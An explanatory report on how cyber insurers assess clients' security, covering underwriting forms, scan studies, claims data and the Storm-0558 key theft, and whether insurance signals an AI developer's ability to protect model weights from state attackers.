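# Cyber insurers as judges of security against state attackers

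## Why might an insurer be a good judge of a company's security?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on a company's computer systems and from some accidental system failures. A typical policy covers the cost of restoring systems and data, the income a firm loses while they are down, and lawsuits from customers whose records have leaked. Before an insurer sells such a policy, its underwriter (the person or team who decides whether to cover a firm, on what terms and at what price) has to judge how well the firm defends itself.

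That view is why insurance comes up in debates about the security of AI developers. The main asset to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer could keep its weights from a hostile state needs an outside opinion, and an insurer is one possible source.

An insurer has a financial reason to judge a company's security accurately, because it pays when a company it covers is breached. If it underestimates the risk, it charges too little and covers the shortfall out of its own capital, and if it overestimates the risk, it charges too much and loses the customer to a competitor. A certifier, meaning a firm that checks companies against a security standard, collects the same fee whether or not attackers later get in. The company being checked usually pays that fee, so leniency may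 win the certifier business. A bad certificate can hurt the certifier's reputation, but somebody else pays for the breach.

Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, add some practical advantages. Insurers often require minimum security standards before they offer cover, warn clients about new vulnerabilities during the policy year, and see what goes wrong across many firms. They also have a real financial stake, since payouts in the US, Canada and the UK cover nearly 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders. But Pain and Romanosky concede that most insurers struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they see little of their clients' internal security, and that some clients withhold information for fear of a higher price. The Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, published the paper, so its concessions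 about insurers' weaknesses are more persuasive than its praise of them.

### How a policy works

The firm pays a premium, usually for a year of cover. If it has a covered loss, it pays the first part, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. With a retention of $1 million and a limit of $10 million, a $4 million loss costs the firm $1 million and the insurer $3 million. If the loss is $15 million, the insurer pays $10 million and the firm pays the other $5 million. Exclusions are clauses that remove a stated kind of loss from cover, whatever its size.

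Few insurers want to carry a very large limit alone, so a large firm's broker stacks several policies in layers. A primary insurer might cover the first $10 million of loss, and a series of excess insurers the next $90 million. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state insurance regulators, shows that US insurers closed 9,941 cyber claims with a payment in 2024 and 28,555 without one. For excess policies, the figures were 514 and 10,802. Layering, together with retentions, probably explains much of why so many claims closed without payment. A firm has good reason to notify every layer of an incident, but most incidents never cause enough loss to reach the excess layers.

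Insurers also buy insurance from reinsurers. The reinsurer either takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and losses (a quota share agreement) or pays only for losses above a threshold (an excess-of-loss agreement). Insurers passed roughly 50–65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, according to the NAIC.

All this weakens the argument that insurers will judge security carefully because their own money is at stake. Suppose the primary insurer in the $100 million stack has a quota share agreement for 60% of its business. A loss that uses up every layer costs the insurers and reinsurers $100 million between them, but the primary insurer loses only $4 million. That is still enough to make it careful. Reinsurers have their own reason to check, but they mostly demand data on primary insurers' whole portfolios rather than inspections of individual clients' networks.

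The kind of policy a firm holds also matters. A standalone cyber policy specifically covers losses from cyber incidents, so its underwriter has to ask about cyber defences. An all-risk property policy covers every cause of loss it does not expressly exclude, so its underwriter may think mainly about fire and flood and take on cyber losses without looking at the firm's network. Insurers call this "silent cyber", and it is how the drug maker Merck came to claim on its property insurance after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017. Such a property policy is not evidence of good cyber security, because the insurer may not have examined the firm's defences.

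Endorsements fall between the two, adding a small amount of cyber cover to some other commercial policy. They made up 3.9% of US cyber premium in 2025 but 62.8% of policies, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) gives nearly 53% of policies, but the growth rates in both accounts fit the higher figure. So a company that reports that it "has cyber insurance" may only have an add-on that no underwriter spent much time on.

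### The size of the market

US cyber insurance premiums came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, up 3.5% from the year before, according to figures Hinton takes from the regulators' 2026 report. Munich Re estimated that worldwide premiums passed $16 billion, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

The NAIC's document from the previous year shows that the regulators calculate the US total by adding the premiums of two groups of insurers. The first is US-based insurers, which report theirs in the Cyber Supplement, a form filed with their annual statements. The second is "alien surplus lines" insurers, which the U.S. Treasury defines as eligible non-US insurers on a list that the NAIC keeps. (Surplus lines insurance covers risks that ordinary state-licensed insurers decline.) The total for 2024 was $9.14 billion, the base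 for the 3.5% growth. In 2025, US-based insurers accounted for $7.46 billion of the total.

The loss ratio (claims costs as a share of premiums) rose from 48.7% to 53%. *Best's Market Segment Report*, from AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, gives the same ratio beside the $7.5 billion of domestic premium, so the ratio appears to cover only the US-based insurers, not the whole $9.46 billion.

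Little of the domestic growth was new business. AM Best attributes it mainly to companies moving cyber business from offshore entities to American ones, and Beazley was the company that did so, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Beazley's premium in the domestic data rose from $185 million to $571 million, an increase about as large as that of the whole domestic market.

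The Cyber Supplement data also exclude captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself. AM Best notes that large companies with sophisticated security have been moving some or all of their cyber risk into captives for several years. These companies are probably the ones that most resemble a leading AI developer. Even if the data included captives, their prices would not reflect an outsider's judgement, because the parent company ultimately bears the loss.

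Individual insurers' results vary widely from year to year. Starr, one of the larger groups, had a cyber loss ratio of 96% in 2024 and under 4% in 2025. Its underwriters probably didn't improve that much in a year. A few large claims can determine a year's result, so even an insurer's own accounts take years to show whether it judges its clients well.

### From a chance of loss to a price

In its simplest form, the price of a policy is

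premium = expected yearly loss ÷ target loss ratio

where the target loss ratio is the share of premium that the insurer plans to pay out in claims. The remainder goes on staff, commissions, reinsurance and profit.

As an illustration, suppose a policy has a limit of $100 million and covers only one possible loss, which has a 1% chance of happening each year and would use up the whole limit. The expected loss is $1 million a year. With a target loss ratio of 60%, the premium is $1 million ÷ 0.6, or about $1.7 million.

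The 1% chance is hard to estimate. If the insurer's evidence fits any chance from 0.1% to 5%, the premium could be anywhere from about $0.17 million to $8.3 million. Insurers can narrow the range for common losses with experience, and those based in the US had 56,323 new cyber claims to learn from in 2025. They learn much more slowly about rare losses. A firm with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. That rises to 99% if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and is still 60% if it is 5%. Ten years without a disaster at a single firm are therefore weak evidence about which yearly chance is right, and an insurer can be badly wrong for a decade without losing money.

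An outsider who sees the premium can use the formula to work out the insurer's estimate. Multiplying $1.7 million by 60% and dividing by the $100 million limit gives about 1%. If the outsider knows only that the target is between 40% and 80%, the same premium implies a chance between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%, which would still be useful.

Real premiums reflect more than a company's security. They include a charge for the capital that the insurer must hold against bad years, and for accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes losses under many policies at once. They also move with competition. In the first quarter of 2026, US cyber prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row, although the loss ratio was rising over the same period. A developer's premium may therefore have dropped in 2025 without any improvement in its security.

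### What counts as a top-tier state attacker

States run everything from routine espionage to operations that take years, and a defence that stops routine espionage may be useless against a longer operation. The most developed scale for AI developers is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions in full. Each definition describes, roughly, the most capable operation in its category.

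| Category | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
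| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

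RAND classifies operations rather than countries, so the same country can appear in two rows. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A top-tier state attacker here means one that mounts an OC5 operation, whose budget can be a thousand times that of a criminal syndicate's OC3 operation.

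Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the security that a system needs against the attacker category of the same number, so SL3 should withstand syndicates and insiders, and SL5 should withstand OC5. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND set a benchmark group of measures for each level. The experts agreed much more closely on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than on OC4 and OC5, so SL4 and SL5 are the least certain levels.

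The definitions have changed little since. A June 2024 revision altered only the acknowledgments, formatting and an appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the attacker categories but rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new set of levels for research know-how. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn the top level into a standard for data centres, but they claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations.

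### Four conditions for an informative judgement

A signal is an observable fact, such as a premium or a refusal to insure, that should change an outsider's estimate of a firm's security. An insurer's decision is a signal about security against OC5 attackers only if four conditions are all true.

1. **The insurer can observe the relevant defences.** RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, among them bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. An underwriter would have to see how a developer vets its staff and guards its buildings as well as how it runs its network.

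2. **The insurer pays if those defences fail.** The policy has to cover the theft of weights by a state, with no exclusion that takes the cover away and a limit large enough to hurt. Somebody also has to notice the theft. Most of the advanced groups that states sponsor stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, according to RAND, and an undiscovered theft produces no claim.

3. **The insurer's terms vary with the quality of the defences.** If a developer at SL2 and a developer at SL4 would get the same price, limit and exclusions, the terms carry no information about the difference between them. This can happen even when the underwriter sees the difference perfectly well, for instance because competition sets the price or because the policy excludes the attacks that only SL4 would stop.

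4. **Outsiders can see the terms.** The NAIC publishes premiums and loss ratios for the largest insurers and premiums by state, and nothing about single policyholders. A regulator would have to get the policy from the developer or its insurer, and would need the exclusions and the retention along with the price. A $1.7 million premium means one thing if the policy covers state theft and something else entirely if it does not.

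## What do underwriters check, and how well does it predict claims?

A company usually applies for cyber cover through a broker, who takes the application to one or more insurers. The underwriter learns most about the company's defences from a form that the company fills in itself. The underwriter also uses a scan of the company's internet-facing systems, and a large company's head of security may have to meet the insurer. Studies that compare scans with insurance claims suggest that scans identify the weakest firms well but are poor at telling the others apart.

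### The application form

A current example is the 31-question *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) from At-Bay, a US cyber insurer. The first questions cover the applicant's industry, revenue, number of employees and websites, and then how many people's sensitive information it holds. Gambling, adult content and cannabis businesses can't get a policy, whatever their security. Several questions concern payment cards, health-privacy rules, wire transfers over $25,000 and copyright, presumably because cyber policies can cover losses in all these areas.

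The security questions are short, and many allow only a yes or no answer. One reads, "Does the Applicant have multi-factor authentication enforced on all email access?" Multi-factor authentication requires a user to give a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. Other questions cover backups and endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour. Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Standard Proposal Form* (2022) covers the same topics in more depth and adds patching, which means installing fixes for known software flaws.

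| Subject | At-Bay, 2026 edition | Chubb, 2022 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-factor login | Whether the firm enforces it on all email access and on all remote access | Where the firm uses it, and whether the loss of one device would expose only one of the factors |
| Endpoint detection | Which product the firm uses, and who watches it at what hours (both optional) | The percentage of endpoints with such software, and whether it blocks suspicious activity automatically |
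| Backups | Whether the firm keeps offline or cloud backups, and whether it has tested its recovery plan in the last year | Whether the firm has tested a full restore, and how it restricts access to the backups |
| Patching | No question | Target number of days for flaws of each severity, and the firm's record against those targets over 12 months |

On Chubb's application form, firms give their target time for fixing critical flaws and how often they met it last year. An underwriter can compare an answer such as "14 days, met 70% of the time" with those of other applicants. The form also includes the question "Do you have a formal patch management process in place?", and a firm that takes three months over every fix could truthfully answer yes.

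The main backup question on At-Bay's form has a similar weakness. It is a single yes-or-no question about whether the applicant keeps offline backups or stores backups with a cloud provider. A firm that keeps disconnected disks in a vault can answer yes, but arguably a firm that only syncs its files to Google Drive can too, even though ransomware that encrypts the originals may also encrypt the synced copies. A follow-up question would distinguish the two firms, but it is optional.

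Insurers ask bigger firms for more information. Travelers, a large US insurer, offers its short form only to applicants with revenue of up to $50 million, according to its *CyberRisk Applications and Forms* page. In its *Cyber Insurance Application* for firms with revenue above $250 million, Beazley asks how often the firm practises restoring its data. It also asks whether the firm has a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for attacks, and whether that team works around the clock or only during working hours.

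Some of these questions fill gaps that underwriters complained about a few years ago. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group of 12 UK-based insurance professionals, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. The participants started with a client's turnover, headcount, sector and number of personal records held. They used headcount as a rough guide to how many computers a firm had and how many people might fall for a phishing email. Then they looked at whether the firm had a chief information security officer, trained its staff, ran firewalls and antivirus software, and patched regularly. They also considered past claims.

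They lacked good information on how clients made and tested backups, and they didn't have reports from penetration testers, whom firms hire to try to break into their systems. At-Bay now asks several questions about backups and has a box to tick for regular penetration tests, but it doesn't ask to see the reports.

Focus group participants also complained about rigid wording. If a form asks whether a firm runs penetration tests quarterly, a firm that runs them more often may feel it has to answer no. Nurse and colleagues recruited the group through contacts and did not compare any of the information with later claims. Their study is a useful record of how a dozen insurers described their work in about 2020, but it can't show whether the questions were good.

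### Who checks the answers?

Nobody outside the applicant company has to confirm its answers on the form. An officer such as the chief executive or general counsel signs At-Bay's form to declare that the answers are true "to the best of their knowledge and belief, after reasonable inquiry". The insurer may make its own enquiries, but the form does not commit it to an audit.

Insurers examine large clients more closely. The focus group's participants described meetings with security chiefs, written reports and detailed presentations, all of which they considered worthwhile for bigger risks. One participant, who trained clients and insurers in cyber security, thought that what underwriters learned from these interviews was at least as important as anything measurable. Underwriters paid attention to how rigorously the security chief answered and whether the answers drew on current technology.

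A good underwriter can probably learn a lot this way, but the information still comes from the client, and the underwriter's judgement is hard for anyone else to check.

Small clients rarely get such attention, because there are too many of them and a small firm that finds one insurer's questions tiresome can go to another. A claims specialist in the group said that asking too many questions puts the customer off, but asking too few costs the insurer later. Nurse and colleagues concluded that the need for business can outweigh the need for a perfect decision. A leading AI developer would presumably get more attention, but its underwriter would face the same commercial pressure.

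### The outside-in scan

An outside-in scan checks a firm's internet-facing systems without relying on the applicant's word. The scanning company first works out which web domains and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) belong to the firm. It then looks for weaknesses that any attacker could see, such as out-of-date server software, open ports (the points where a machine accepts connections from the network), badly configured encryption and email settings that let impostors send mail in the firm's name. Repeated scans also show how quickly the firm patches its software. The scanning company usually summarizes the results as a set of scores.

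Insurers now routinely use scan data. *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reports that 32 of 34 insurers used it in some way, but only 23 used it in underwriting. Thirteen bought it from more than one supplier.

When Gallagher Re compared how five of the suppliers ranked the same companies, the rankings were inconsistent, and the overall scores often gave weight to data of little or no value for predicting claims. Part of the problem is that firms are hard to match to their systems, because many insurers did not record their clients' web addresses. False alarms and infrequent updates also contribute.

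A scan also stops at the edge of the network. It can detect a server that accepts remote logins from the internet, but it generally can't show whether staff need a second factor to reach a backup system inside the building, so the underwriter has to rely on the form for that.

### The quote, and the year that follows

The underwriter then either declines the firm or quotes a premium, a limit, a retention and any special conditions. The focus group's participants said that insurers often take on a risk unless it is clearly unacceptable, and put protective measures around it. Gallagher Re says that scan results might, for example, lead an insurer to refuse a firm that leaves Remote Desktop Protocol, a tool for controlling a Windows computer remotely, open to the internet. A poor score on a particular measure could also lead the insurer to impose a sublimit, a lower cap on one kind of loss.

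Insurers seldom fed scan results directly into the price in 2023. If that is still true, an outsider who sees only the premium could miss much of what the underwriter thought of the firm. A firm with weak defences might pay about the same as a similar firm with strong ones but get a worse policy.

Some insurers keep scanning after the policy begins. At-Bay requires each applicant to name a full-time employee who can receive security notifications, and CFC's policy wording *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) offers clients help finding vulnerabilities and threats aimed at them. When a dangerous new flaw appears, the insurer can look up which clients have it and warn them. According to Gallagher Re, fewer than 25% of clients actively responded even in the most effective of these programmes. The warnings may still be worth sending, since they cost little and can prevent a claim.

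The client applies again at the end of the year. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2026) asks about changes since the last form and any expected over the next 12 months. Between applications, a firm's internal defences could weaken without the underwriter knowing.

### When an answer is false

Multi-factor login became a common condition of cover after May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, the largest oil pipeline in the United States, for several days. JD Supra (2022), a legal publisher, supports the requirement by citing a year-long study by Google and two universities. According to JD Supra, multi-factor login blocked 100% of automated bots, 99% of bulk phishing and 66% of targeted attacks on Google accounts. Insurers had good reason to ask about it, though it was noticeably less effective against attackers who had chosen a particular victim.

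International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied for a policy from Travelers in March 2022. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the company's president signed the application and a separate statement about multi-factor login, and that cover began on 4 April. The policy was for $1 million. In May, ransomware hit the company, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

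According to JD Supra's summary of the complaint Travelers later filed, ICS had declared that it required multi-factor login for web-based email, remote access, and administrators' access to servers, backups and network equipment. After the attack, Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor login only to protect the firewall. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a security newsletter for the health sector, adds that the attackers had accessed a server that lacked it.

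Travelers refunded the premium and, on 6 July, asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. An insurer generally doesn't have to prove that the client meant to deceive it, only that the false statement was material, meaning that the truth would have affected the insurer's decision. Travelers argued that it would not have sold the policy had it known the truth.

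Travelers and ICS settled on 26 August. Under their agreement, quoted in Insurance Journal, the policy was "null and void, from its inception", so it covered nobody for any past, present or future claim. Each side paid its own legal costs. *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, by the insurance broker Lockton, describes the outcome as a judgment for Travelers, but ICS had consented to it. The court therefore never tried the facts, and Travelers' account of what ICS did or didn't protect remains an allegation. But ICS gave up its cover soon after an attack, which suggests it did not expect to win.

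A firm that gives a false answer on its application form can lose all its cover when it needs it, so a signed form deserves more belief than a company's marketing. But Travelers learned of the problem only because ICS made a claim. If no attack had followed, the false answer might have gone undetected for years.

The right to rescind also gives an insurer less reason to check a client's answers before it sells a policy. If the answers are true, the insurer has priced the risk on the right facts. If they are false, it may be able to avoid paying the claim. Checking still has some value, because lawsuits are expensive and a court may decide that an answer was not false or did not matter. A regulator who relies on the insurer's checks has no similar protection against false answers.

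Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls* suggested that the case could change how underwriters treat such declarations. Travelers' *Multi-Factor Authentication Supplement* (2023), dated the following March, still relies on the client's word. It covers the same kinds of access, requires an executive's signature and has the signer confirm that the head of IT security helped with the answers. That confirmation should catch honest mistakes by executives who don't know their own networks, but it would do little about a security chief who is mistaken or dishonest.

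### Do the scans predict claims?

Reinsurance brokers are well placed to study this because they work for many insurers and collect claims from all of them. For a 2023 study, Gallagher Re used policies from an 18-month period, across several countries and industries, and the claims that clients reported in the period that followed. It matched each firm with scan data from Bitsight, which sells security ratings. It trained a statistical model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no company in both parts.

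The analysts' main model used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. They also ran simple regressions on one factor at a time, partly to check the more complicated model.

Revenue and industry predicted the frequency of claims better than anything in the scans. That makes sense, since a bigger firm has more computers, more employees to trick and more money to extort. Patching speed was the best predictor from the scans, especially for malware. Most of the 22 scan factors were so closely related that they didn't improve the predictions once the model included the best few.

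Gallagher Re then sorted the policies into five equal groups by predicted risk. The worst group had clearly more claims, but the model did not separate the other 80% of firms well. For business email compromise, in which fraudsters take over or imitate a company mailbox, the worst 60% had a higher risk. The analysts thought this might be because such frauds depend partly on human error, which a scan can't detect.

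Patching speed over a full year predicted claims better than a single reading did, but it is unclear from the report whether that year came before the policy began or overlapped with it. If it overlapped, the underwriter could not have had all the data when quoting, so the result would overstate how useful the scan is at that point.

Gallagher Re's 2024 follow-up, *Scanning the Horizon*, used a larger sample of more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries, with over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. Ranked by scan data alone, the worst fifth of firms were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as the best fifth. The multiple rose to 6.93 when the model also included each firm's industry, revenue, location and policy limit, none of which measures how well the firm defends itself.

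Revenue was again the strongest predictor. The number of IP addresses a firm uses came second, ahead of every scan measure of weakness. The IP count is also a measure of size, although it correlates surprisingly little with revenue. A firm that improves its patching still can't do much about its size, so a big company with excellent security may look like a worse prospect than a small one with mediocre security.

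The model can't measure exactly how much each factor matters. Patching speed is the most useful of Bitsight's traditional risk scores in one of the 2024 charts, but ranks much lower in another that includes revenue, IP addresses and the services each firm uses. Gallagher Re warns that its model may split importance among overlapping factors. Revenue's ranking was consistent across both studies, so it deserves more confidence than the order of the security measures below it.

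Bitsight supplied the scan data for the 2024 study and sells such data to insurers. Gallagher Re did the analysis and gave Bitsight no access to the claims, which is reassuring. But Gallagher Re sells tools for using scan data in underwriting, so both companies benefit if scanning looks valuable. This makes the less flattering results easier to trust. A firm's size predicts claims better than its security does, most of the scores are redundant, and in both studies the model did poorly at distinguishing among the better 80% of firms.

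### How much money would better selection save?

Gallagher Re estimates that insurers' loss ratio would have been 16.35% lower if they had left out the worst fifth of firms, but does not specify whether the cut is relative or in percentage points. US-based insurers had a loss ratio of 53% in 2025, which a relative cut would lower to about 44% and a cut in percentage points to about 37%.

As a rough estimate, if the other four groups all had the same claim rate and the worst had 3.17 times that rate, the worst group would account for 3.17 ÷ 7.17, or about 44%, of all claims. If its firms paid average premiums and had average-sized claims, dropping them would remove 44% of claim costs and 20% of premium income. The loss ratio would fall by about 30%, from 53% to 37%.

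That matches the published figure if it is in percentage points. If it is a relative cut, as the wording more naturally suggests, the saving is only about half of what the calculation predicts. The most likely explanation would then be that the worst firms were already paying higher premiums, perhaps because they were larger, or that their claims were smaller than average. Under either reading, the estimate is retrospective. An insurer that dropped a fifth of its clients would also lose their premiums and might have to spread its fixed costs over fewer policies.

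### What the studies leave out

A factor can predict claims without being a weakness. Companies were more likely to have a claim, whatever their revenue, if Bitsight had used staff as well as software to identify their systems, although the staff's work would not cause break-ins. Companies whose email security gateway, a filter for dangerous messages, was visible from outside also had more claims. Gallagher Re suspects that a visible gateway is a sign of poor configuration, which is plausible but untested. An underwriter can use both facts to rank firms, but they would be poor advice on how to become safer.

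Neither study tested the answers on application forms, so the results do not show whether firms that report having multi-factor login or backups make fewer claims. The sample also comes only from firms that had insurance, and by 2022 many insurers were refusing applicants without multi-factor login. If nearly every firm in the data has a defence, or says it does, researchers can learn little from the data about what happens to firms that lack it.

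The claims records are also inconsistent. Insurers describe similar incidents in different ways, so Gallagher Re is more confident in its ransomware findings than in its email fraud findings. It also focused on how often firms claim and did only early work on how much the claims cost. A firm that is less likely than average to claim could still face a much larger loss when it does.

Other kinds of evidence on security measures are also patchy. Gallagher Re quotes a 2024 paper by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, who found that no authority collects the evidence and ranks security measures by how well they work. Claims data are valuable partly because companies have strong reasons to keep quiet about successful attacks, but an insured firm must report an attack to be paid.

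### What a score means for one firm

The scores rank firms within a portfolio, the full set of policies an insurer has sold. Gallagher Re tested the ranking with the Gini coefficient, which is 100% if a model puts every firm in the right order of risk and about 0% if it does no better than chance. Models that used both scan data and company data did better than models that used only one. But the scale of the published chart stops at 50%, so even the best models were far from a perfect ranking.

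The 2024 sample had about one claim for every 60 firms, or roughly 1.6%. If we again simplify by assuming that four groups have equal rates and the worst has 3.17 times that rate, the claim rate is about 1.1% in the better groups and 3.6% in the worst. An insurer with 10,000 policies in each category would expect about 110 claims from the better groups and 360 from the worst, which is a large enough difference to justify paying a scanning company.

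The same figures are much less informative about a single firm. They imply that more than 96% of the firms in the worst group had no claim, and that about 56% of all claims came from firms outside it. Learning that a company is not in the worst group lowers its estimated chance of a claim only from 1.6% to 1.1%, and does not show whether its defences are excellent or ordinary.

A firm can rank in the best fifth because it is small or because the other firms are worse, so a good rank does not prove that it meets a high standard. If every firm in the portfolio improved equally, the ranking would stay the same.

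The measures that best predict claims also change as attackers change their methods. Gallagher Re thought that signs of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, might have been valuable in 2016 and 2017, but they added nothing in its own data. Between its two studies, weaknesses in mobile apps became more important and open ports less so. The malware claims behind these results came largely from automated, untargeted ransomware, so a model trained on them could be quite wrong about which firms are more vulnerable to a patient state attacker.

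## Do these checks say anything about state attackers?

A firm that rarely makes an insurance claim is probably either good at keeping criminals out or of little interest to them. Its claims record is evidence of how well it would resist a hostile state only if the same defences work against both criminals and states. Some do, so a firm that fails an insurer's ordinary checks is very likely weak against a state too. But passing those checks is much weaker evidence that a firm could resist a state, partly because of the kinds of attack that end up in insurers' data.

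### Most claims come from crime

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US cyber claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, including 38,181 with recorded losses. The claims come from members of CyberAcuView, an organisation that pools insurers' data. Verizon sorts incidents into ransomware, business email compromise, and attacks or failures that reach a firm through its software or service providers, with no category for espionage or attacks by states.

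| Sector | Claims | Ransomware | Business email compromise | Software or service provider | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education | 3,577 | 41% | 14% | 2% | 43% |
| Healthcare | 8,643 | 39% | 22% | 1% | 38% |
| Manufacturing | 4,965 | 45% | 18% | Not listed | 37% |
| Public administration | 1,752 | 64% | 6% | 1% | 29% |
| Retail | 4,007 | 32% | 13% | 15% | 40% |

The last column is 100% minus the types that Verizon lists, and it is approximate because the types can overlap. Some of the remainder could be espionage, and the named categories may also include state attacks. For example, malware planted in widely used software counts as a supply chain incident, whoever planted it. TechTarget's *Why cyber insurance won't cover the next generation of attacks* also cites a Microsoft report that Chinese state-linked groups have adopted ransomware tactics to obscure who they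 are. So the data probably include some state attacks, but without labels an insurer can't use them to learn which defences worked against states.

Other claims data have the same gap. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* attributes 26% of 10,402 claims to ransomware, 19% to business email compromise and 15% to a "hacker", who could be a thief or a spy. *Top 3 Cyber Insurance Incident Claims* (Alger, 2026) lists the insurer Cowbell's three largest categories as data breaches, cybercrime and extortion. A data breach could also be the work of either kind of attacker.

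State attackers show up much more often in Verizon's yearly study of security breaches, which draws on investigations and public disclosures. In the *2026 DBIR* (2026), state-affiliated groups account for close to 15% of a sample of 16,491 breaches by outside attackers. The true share may be lower, because Verizon collected data in bulk from publicly known espionage campaigns. Still, investigators evidently see a good deal of state activity that insurers don't see or don't record as such.

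### Spying may leave no claim

An attack becomes a claim only if the victim discovers it and has a loss that the policy covers. Espionage may meet neither condition.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key shows how hard discovery can be. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, its identity system issues a token, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the key can forge tokens and read mail without a password. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the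 group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department had paid for a premium service that logged access to each mailbox and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Few, if any, of the other victims had those logs. The US cyber defence agency CISA later concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in them, so a victim's chance of finding the intrusion depended heavily on whether it had bought and studied the logs.

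Microsoft also couldn't work out how or when the key had left the company. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an attacker with a quantum computer, and still had no answer nine months later. In September 2023 it said the key had most probably come from a crash dump, a file that Windows saves when a computer fails. It soon realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. An insurer that relied on the published account during those six months would have drawn the wrong lesson.

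Storm-0558 was caught only because it used the key against Microsoft's own servers. A state that copied an AI developer's weights could run the model on its own computers without connecting to the developer's network again. The developer would have to detect the copying itself, and Microsoft did not detect the copying of its key.

Even if the victim discovers the theft, it may have little to claim for. Verizon divides the losses in its claims data into four types: money lost to the attacker through extortion or fraud, income lost during an interruption, the cost of response and recovery, and liability to others. If a spy reads a firm's email, the firm's only cost may be the investigators' bill, which may be smaller than the retention. Copying a trade secret doesn't interrupt the business. The firm may lose its lead over a competitor, but that isn't one of the four types.

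Claims can understate even obvious losses. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, describes ten large companies whose losses were about 2 to 140 times $22 million, the threshold for the top 2.5% of large-company claims in Verizon's data. Cyberwrite, which sells loss models to insurers, made the comparison and deliberately chose severe cases, so the comparison is a poor guide to the usual gap.

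Destructive state attacks are more likely than espionage to produce claims. In March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the network of Stryker, a medical technology company. Handala, an Iran-linked group, said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices, though TechTarget notes that nobody had confirmed who was responsible. A company can't overlook an attack like that, and the costs start immediately. Insurers will therefore learn about state attackers disproportionately from sabotage rather than from espionage, such as stealing model weights.

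### How much would a clean record prove?

Suppose that ten AI developers operate for five years and none of them discovers that a state has stolen its weights. That gives an insurer 50 firm-years of experience. If each developer has the same chance, p, of a theft in each year, and the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of no thefts is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

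(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 5.8%

The record is therefore still compatible with a yearly chance of theft of about 6% per firm, or an average of about three thefts every 50 firm-years.

This assumes that somebody discovers every theft. If each theft has only a 30% chance of discovery, the yearly chance of a discovered theft is 0.3p, and the calculation becomes:

(1 − 0.3p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 19%

If the chance of discovery is 30%, the upper bound on the theft rate is roughly 20% a year, or nearly ten undiscovered thefts in the 50 firm-years. If the chance is 10%, the bound rises to 58%. Both chances are illustrations, since nobody can count the thefts that remain secret. The true rate might be close to zero in all these cases, but the clean record can't establish that.

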